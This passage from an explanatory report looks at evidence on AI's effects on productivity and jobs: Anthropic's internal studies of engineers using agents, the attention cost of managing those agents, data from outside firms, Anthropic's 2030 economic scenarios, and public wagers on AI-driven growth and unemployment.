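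To find out whether AI caused these gains, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added much more code after they started. The company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. But the researchers acknowledge that the engineers chose when to adopt. Someone about to start a large project has a good reason to set up an agent, and would have written a lot of code that month anyway. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, for the reasons that led METR to time whole tasks instead.

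A year earlier, Anthropic had surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported being about 50% more productive with AI. Most thought they could completely hand over no more than a fifth of their work. The later study relies much less on self-reports, which is an improvement because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

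*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent spent about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent would shorten these sessions by only about a fifth. Employees get around this by running several sessions at once, but then they have to divide their attention among them.

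Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take employees, at 250 words a minute, just to read what their agents write in a week. Hochstein lists the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

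Engineers don't have time to read most of what their agents produce, so they have to decide what to check or get other agents to check it. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22% in a year. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. Some employees built an agent to sort the requests from other agents, and some wrote performance reviews for their agents.

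The median Anthropic employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before, partly because the company had grown. Among technical staff who don't manage anyone, the increase was 16%. One team that used to write short texts for the company's website handed that work to AI in the spring and moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. People who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month than in 2025.

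So far this looks like the middle stage Amodei described in May, in which people do more of whatever part of the job AI can't do. It helped that Anthropic had so much other work for its employees. An insurer with steady sales would have less use for a writer whose texts AI now produces.

### Why other firms may not follow

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. It has removed most of the obstacles that Amodei listed to Patel, since its staff don't have to persuade a legal department that Claude is worth buying. But it is unusual in other ways. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimates in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* that Anthropic's staff grew from 1,611 in early 2025 to 4,747 by mid-2026. A firm that grows this fast can change its mix of staff without dismissing anyone. Anthropic was also preparing for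 a huge share sale, so it could attract experienced people whom most companies could never hire, and it may have wanted fewer juniors partly for that reason.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the study, which describes its product as powerful enough to reshape a company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and framing weeks before the expected share sale. These concerns are a reason to want outside data, though a company trying only to reassure investors might not have disclosed that its engineers can't read their agents' work.

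Outside data on programmers suggest smaller effects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so those that had just started could be compared with those that hadn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over into more software or into changes in employment. With agents, reviewing code took longer and more of it needed corrections. At Anthropic, agents' code had lasted as well as people's, so other firms may be getting worse results from similar tools, or checking the code more strictly. All 718 firms use the same engineering analytics platform, so they probably manage their programmers more closely than most firms do.

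For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists carried out 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. People described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. These companies had already chosen to pay for Claude, and people speaking to a supplier's researchers may be more willing to talk about positions they never filled than about colleagues they dismissed. Even so, the payroll data also show less hiring with few layoffs.

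### The order of change

Firms have cut hiring before laying off workers, as Axios described in 2025. But they can go a long time without moving on to layoffs, and they also hire less whenever business is slow.

The order in which AI affects different occupations is less clear. Amodei told Patel that software would change first, and the way programmers work has changed more than any other office job. But this hasn't yet greatly reduced the number of programmers, perhaps because they can start another project when AI writes the code. Customer service staff may be less protected, because they have no extra complaints to handle when a chatbot resolves one.

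Physical work has changed least, as Amodei expected, and AI may be adding jobs there for now. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000. There is much less evidence on junior lawyers, consultants and financial analysts, although they are central to Amodei's forecast. Studies of occupations exposed to AI usually group them with programmers and customer service staff, so a fall in hiring of programmers could account for much of the effect these studies find.

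### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The model of the American economy that Anthropic published in September has three scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme, annual growth reaches 15% and almost one office worker in five is unemployed, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). If office workers are half of the workforce and unemployment among everyone else stays at 4%, national unemployment would be 11–12%, near the bottom of Amodei's range of 10–20%.

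High growth and high unemployment can occur together because output no longer depends as much on how many people work. If AI doubles what an accounting firm can do and the firm needs only 80 of its 100 accountants, the firm produces more while 20 people look for work. The 15% must be the growth rate near the end of the period, because the projected size of the economy in January 2030 implies an average of only 9.4% a year. Growth of 3.5%, 7%, 12.5% and 15% in successive years would produce that average.

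Each scenario assumes that AI has modest, substantial or extreme effects, and the model calculates what would follow for growth and jobs. In the October survey, which used the same model, differing beliefs about time saved were the biggest reason the answers of the public and of Anthropic's staff implied such different growth. So the 15% probably depends heavily on an assumption about time saved, which researchers still struggle to measure even for programmers. Nothing in the 2026 job figures resembles the extreme scenario yet, though most of the growth in the path above comes in the last two years.

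Some people have bet on growth this fast. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager from August between a group including the philosopher William MacAskill and a group including the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if real American output per person rises at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. His side staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of winning is above 20%.

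### DeBoer's bet on a normal economy

In February 2026, around the time of the Patel interview, the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029, according to precariatmusings in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. The bet covers jobs as well as growth. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic measures because they are "more-or-less objective", whereas people can argue forever about whether a machine counts as AGI.

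DeBoer set 17 conditions and would have to be right about all of them. The table gives the main ones, most of them from the copy of the list in *zeshen's shortform*.

| Measure | DeBoer loses if |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | It is above 18% |
| People aged 25–54 working or looking for work | They are fewer than 68% |
| Jobs in any single official occupational category | They fall by 50% or more |
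| Jobs in professional and business services | They fall by more than 35% |
| Size of the economy, after inflation | It shrinks by more than 30% or grows by more than 35% |
| Labor productivity | It grows more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| Extra earnings of college graduates | They fall below 30% |
| Share of income going to the top 1% | It reaches 35% |

These limits are very wide. American unemployment peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and just under 15% in the pandemic, and it hasn't reached 18% since the 1930s. If it were 15% in February 2029, about 19 million more Americans would be out of work than today and Amodei's forecast would have come true, but deBoer would still meet his condition. The economy could also grow 10% a year for three years, as Amodei thought possible, and stay just inside the limit. The bet therefore tests whether AI upends the economy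 by early 2029, a stronger claim than Amodei's with an earlier deadline.

The condition about single occupations is the easiest for deBoer to lose. Some official occupational categories are so small that one could lose half its jobs without anyone outside it noticing, and zeshen sided with deBoer on everything except this condition. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will the US economy still be normal* gave this condition a 71% chance of holding. Traders in a separate Manifold market, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, gave him a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions. If both prices were right, he would meet the other 16 about 86% of the time when the occupational condition held.

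Alexander declined the offer, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which also wrongly attributes to Amodei a claim that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Declining was consistent with Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions* (2026), where he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. Someone who gave those odds and expected firms to take a year or two to adopt such a system would have little reason to bet on chaos by early 2029.

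A smaller bet will be settled sooner and has a stricter limit. In May 2025, Vasco Grilo agreed to donate $2,000 to an organization of the forecaster David Manheim's choice if American unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027, and Manheim agreed to donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice if it didn't (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). At those stakes, the bet made sense for Manheim only if he thought the chance of such high unemployment was at least one in three. For him to win, unemployment would now have to double almost at once and stay there, or rise even higher later in the year.
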